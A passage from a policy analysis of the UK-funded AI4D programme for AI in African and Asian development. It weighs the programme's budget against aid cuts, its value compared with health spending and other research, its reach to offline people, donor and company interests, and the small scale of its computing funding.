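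In principle the two programmes complement each other. AI4D pays for labs, data and computing in Africa and Asia, which scientists there could use for the new projects. Climate modelling is already one expected use of the Cape Town cluster. As an example of what such work can achieve, South Sudan's flood task force now uses a forecasting model to prepare for floods. The FCDO's research portfolio paid for that model separately.

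The new programme belongs to the GRTD portfolio, so it will probably draw on the same shrinking budget as AI4D. Five projects at £2 million each, for example, would cost almost as much as a year of AI4D. Drug discovery and crop engineering also suit British universities and companies, and the rules for government aid research include an instruction to "promote UK leadership" in AI, so the new programme may gain support within government more easily. The clearest sign that it adds to AI4D would be money for AI4D's own labs. If its projects go mainly to British institutions while AI4D's grants shrink, the two programmes are competing for money.

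### Canada and the other funders

IDRC couldn't easily make up for a British cut. Its share of the partnership is £10.6 million, so it would have to more than double its contribution to cover a £15 million gap. IDRC gets most of its income from the Canadian parliament, and Canada is also cutting aid. After IDRC made its commitments to AI4D, the federal budget of November 2025 cut CAD 2.7 billion from international assistance over four years.

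Other governments are also cutting aid. Global aid fell by 23.1% in 2025, the largest drop on record, and the OECD expects it to keep falling, according to ICAI. Germany and Japan, both members of the AI4D Funders Collaborative, are among those making cuts, and USAID has already closed. That leaves the Gates Foundation and Google's charitable arm as the members best placed to pay for more. They could keep the languages hub running but would have more say over what it does. They would also have less reason than a government to pay for work on AI regulation or public policy research.

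### The case for spending aid on AI

The UK government argues that AI will widen inequality if governments leave it to the market. The FCDO warns in its review of AI4D that without quick and careful policy work, AI could make existing gaps between and within countries much worse. Companies build first for customers who can pay, so people in poor districts who speak less common languages may wait a long time for tools that work.

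This is persuasive for some of AI4D's work and less so for the rest. Aid makes the most difference when it funds work that has little market, such as collecting speech data for languages with few speakers, testing for dangerous medical advice, or helping regulators without engineers.

The FCDO also argues that university labs are a lasting way to develop local talent. Trained researchers can keep working for decades, but they can also move abroad or take better-paid jobs with private companies, and a lab can close when its grant ends. Through another programme, the FCDO and IDRC already help more than 20 African national science funding agencies award research grants. If those agencies took over some of AI4D's labs after 2029, the expertise would be more likely to stay. Many of the agencies have small budgets, so AI4D would need to start talks with them soon.

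Supporters can also point out that AI4D is a small part of the aid budget. At £11.6 million a year, it would take 13p of every £100 of British aid in 2027–28, and cancelling it would offset just over 1% of the £874 million fall in aid to Africa. However, £11.6 million is a large sum compared with what many African countries will still receive. It is more than twice what the UK will spend each year on country aid in Malawi or Kenya by 2028–29.

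### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

Bond argues that work on innovation and private finance "can only ever be supplementary to grant-based support" for the people who need it most. It was criticising the government's whole approach, but the argument applies to AI4D too. A new AI project is hard to justify to the families affected by the FCDO's cuts in Malawi. The FCDO expects those cuts to leave about 250,000 adolescents a year without modern family planning, and to put 20,000 children at risk of dropping out of school because school meals will end.

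To be a better use of aid, AI4D would have to do more good than the same £58 million given to the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Cooper told parliament that Britain's £850 million for the fund should save up to 1.3 million lives. That is about £650 per life, so £58 million would save about 89,000 people at the same rate. The real number would be much lower, because "up to" figures are optimistic and an extra pound usually achieves less than the average one, so this rough comparison assumes 9,000.

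For comparison, roughly one birth in 100 in Nigeria ends in the mother's death. If a service like PROMPTS prevented 5% of those deaths, it would save about 520 lives for every million births it covered, so it would have to cover about 17 million births to save 9,000 lives. The Kenyan trial couldn't show whether PROMPTS saves any lives.

AI4D's defenders can fairly reply that it is a research programme and should be compared with other research. Most research projects achieve little, but a few achieve a great deal. The FCDO's research portfolio supported the Medicines for Malaria Venture, a partnership that has brought 19 malaria products to market and prevented an estimated 1.83 million deaths. In its early years, the partnership would also have looked like a poor use of money that could have paid for bed nets.

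The comparison also sets a high standard. New malaria drugs had to pass clinical trials before doctors gave them to millions of people. Another study in the portfolio found that diagnosing heavy bleeding after birth early, and giving several treatments together, reduced the risk by 60%. The World Health Organization then changed its guidelines. AI4D has nothing comparable yet. It is a reasonable gamble for a research budget if the funders test its tools properly and stop paying for those that don't work, but it would be much harder to defend as a replacement for health services or schools.

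The case for electricity is similar. The FCDO estimates that innovations from its clean energy research have improved access for 37 million people, compared with the 1,100 people AI4D's tools reached in its first year. The energy programme is older and much larger, so the gap is weak evidence of which is better value. But electricity also makes AI more useful, because a village without it gets no benefit from a chatbot.

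### People who are offline

Many of the people AI4D is meant to help have no internet connection, and some have no phone. The UK is paying for AI in African languages, but Vota, in his criticism of the UK's digital strategy, could find no budget for the strategy's target of getting more people online. If they stay offline, the tools will mostly help people in towns who are already better off.

Some useful tools work for people without internet access. PROMPTS works by text message, and a speech recogniser can work over an ordinary phone call. Other tools can help people who don't use a device at all. A flood forecast can help a family that has never owned a phone when officials in South Sudan use it to decide where to send boats. A nurse with one connected tablet could use a translation tool with hundreds of patients.

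AI4D could reduce the problem by favouring tools that work on basic phones or through health workers and farm advisers. It should also report how many users live in rural areas and how many had no internet access, because the total number of users could rise quickly even if the programme missed the people it was set up for.

### Whose interests the programme serves

Aid for AI can also help the donor. In its research paper, the FCDO describes science as "a strategic asset" that can strengthen alliances and help British diplomats gain access. The 11 principles that government departments follow for aid research include UK strategic interests as a "secondary benefit". AI4D's New Delhi announcement came in a press release mostly about British jobs and investment. Chapman told the International Development Committee that "alleviating poverty" remains the main purpose of aid, but a programme can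 formally serve that purpose while choosing its countries and partners for diplomatic reasons.

AI4D has some protection against this because IDRC, not a British ministry, chooses the grantees, and most of them are local universities and charities. British diplomats may gain goodwill from the programme, but that does no harm if the work is useful. A better test of independence is whether AI4D will fund research that embarrasses British or American AI companies, such as a study showing that one of their leading models gives dangerous medical advice in Amharic.

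Technology companies benefit more directly. If half of the Cape Town budget goes on servers, about £2.4 million will go to hardware companies, mainly Nvidia. Google and Microsoft can also use the languages hub's open datasets in commercial products. Some of this benefit is unavoidable, since nobody in Africa makes advanced GPUs. The funders could still ask the companies for more in return, such as free access to their best models for grantees, or a promise to publish error rates in the languages whose data they use.

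### Is £58 million too small to matter?

£58 million buys little computing power. Based on Manouan and colleagues' figures, renting the computing that Meta used to train Llama 3 405B, a 2024 model that is now out of date, would cost about USD 77 million, or roughly £58 million, at September 2025 prices. The UK programme spreads the same amount over several years and dozens of projects.

India's public funding for AI is also much larger. In March 2024, its cabinet approved about 104 billion rupees for a national AI programme, including about 46 billion for computing. The computing money was worth a little over £400 million at the time, around 90 times the whole budget of the African Compute Initiative. Even in South Africa, the 400 B300 GPUs that three companies are installing would cost about £21 million at late 2025 prices, more than four times the university's budget.

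The UK can't close Africa's computing gap with AI4D, and ministers shouldn't suggest that it will. The cluster will still help the researchers who get time on it, but an extra £5 million for computing would add little to the continent's total supply.

The same sum goes much further in other parts of the programme. Five million pounds would pay for about 30 full trials at J-PAL's maximum of USD 200,000 each. There are very few good trials of AI in poor countries today. The same amount would increase the languages hub's £8 million budget by more than 60%. The whole £58 million would cover about 300 grants of LINGUA Africa's largest size, and many of them could go to languages that no large company plans to support.
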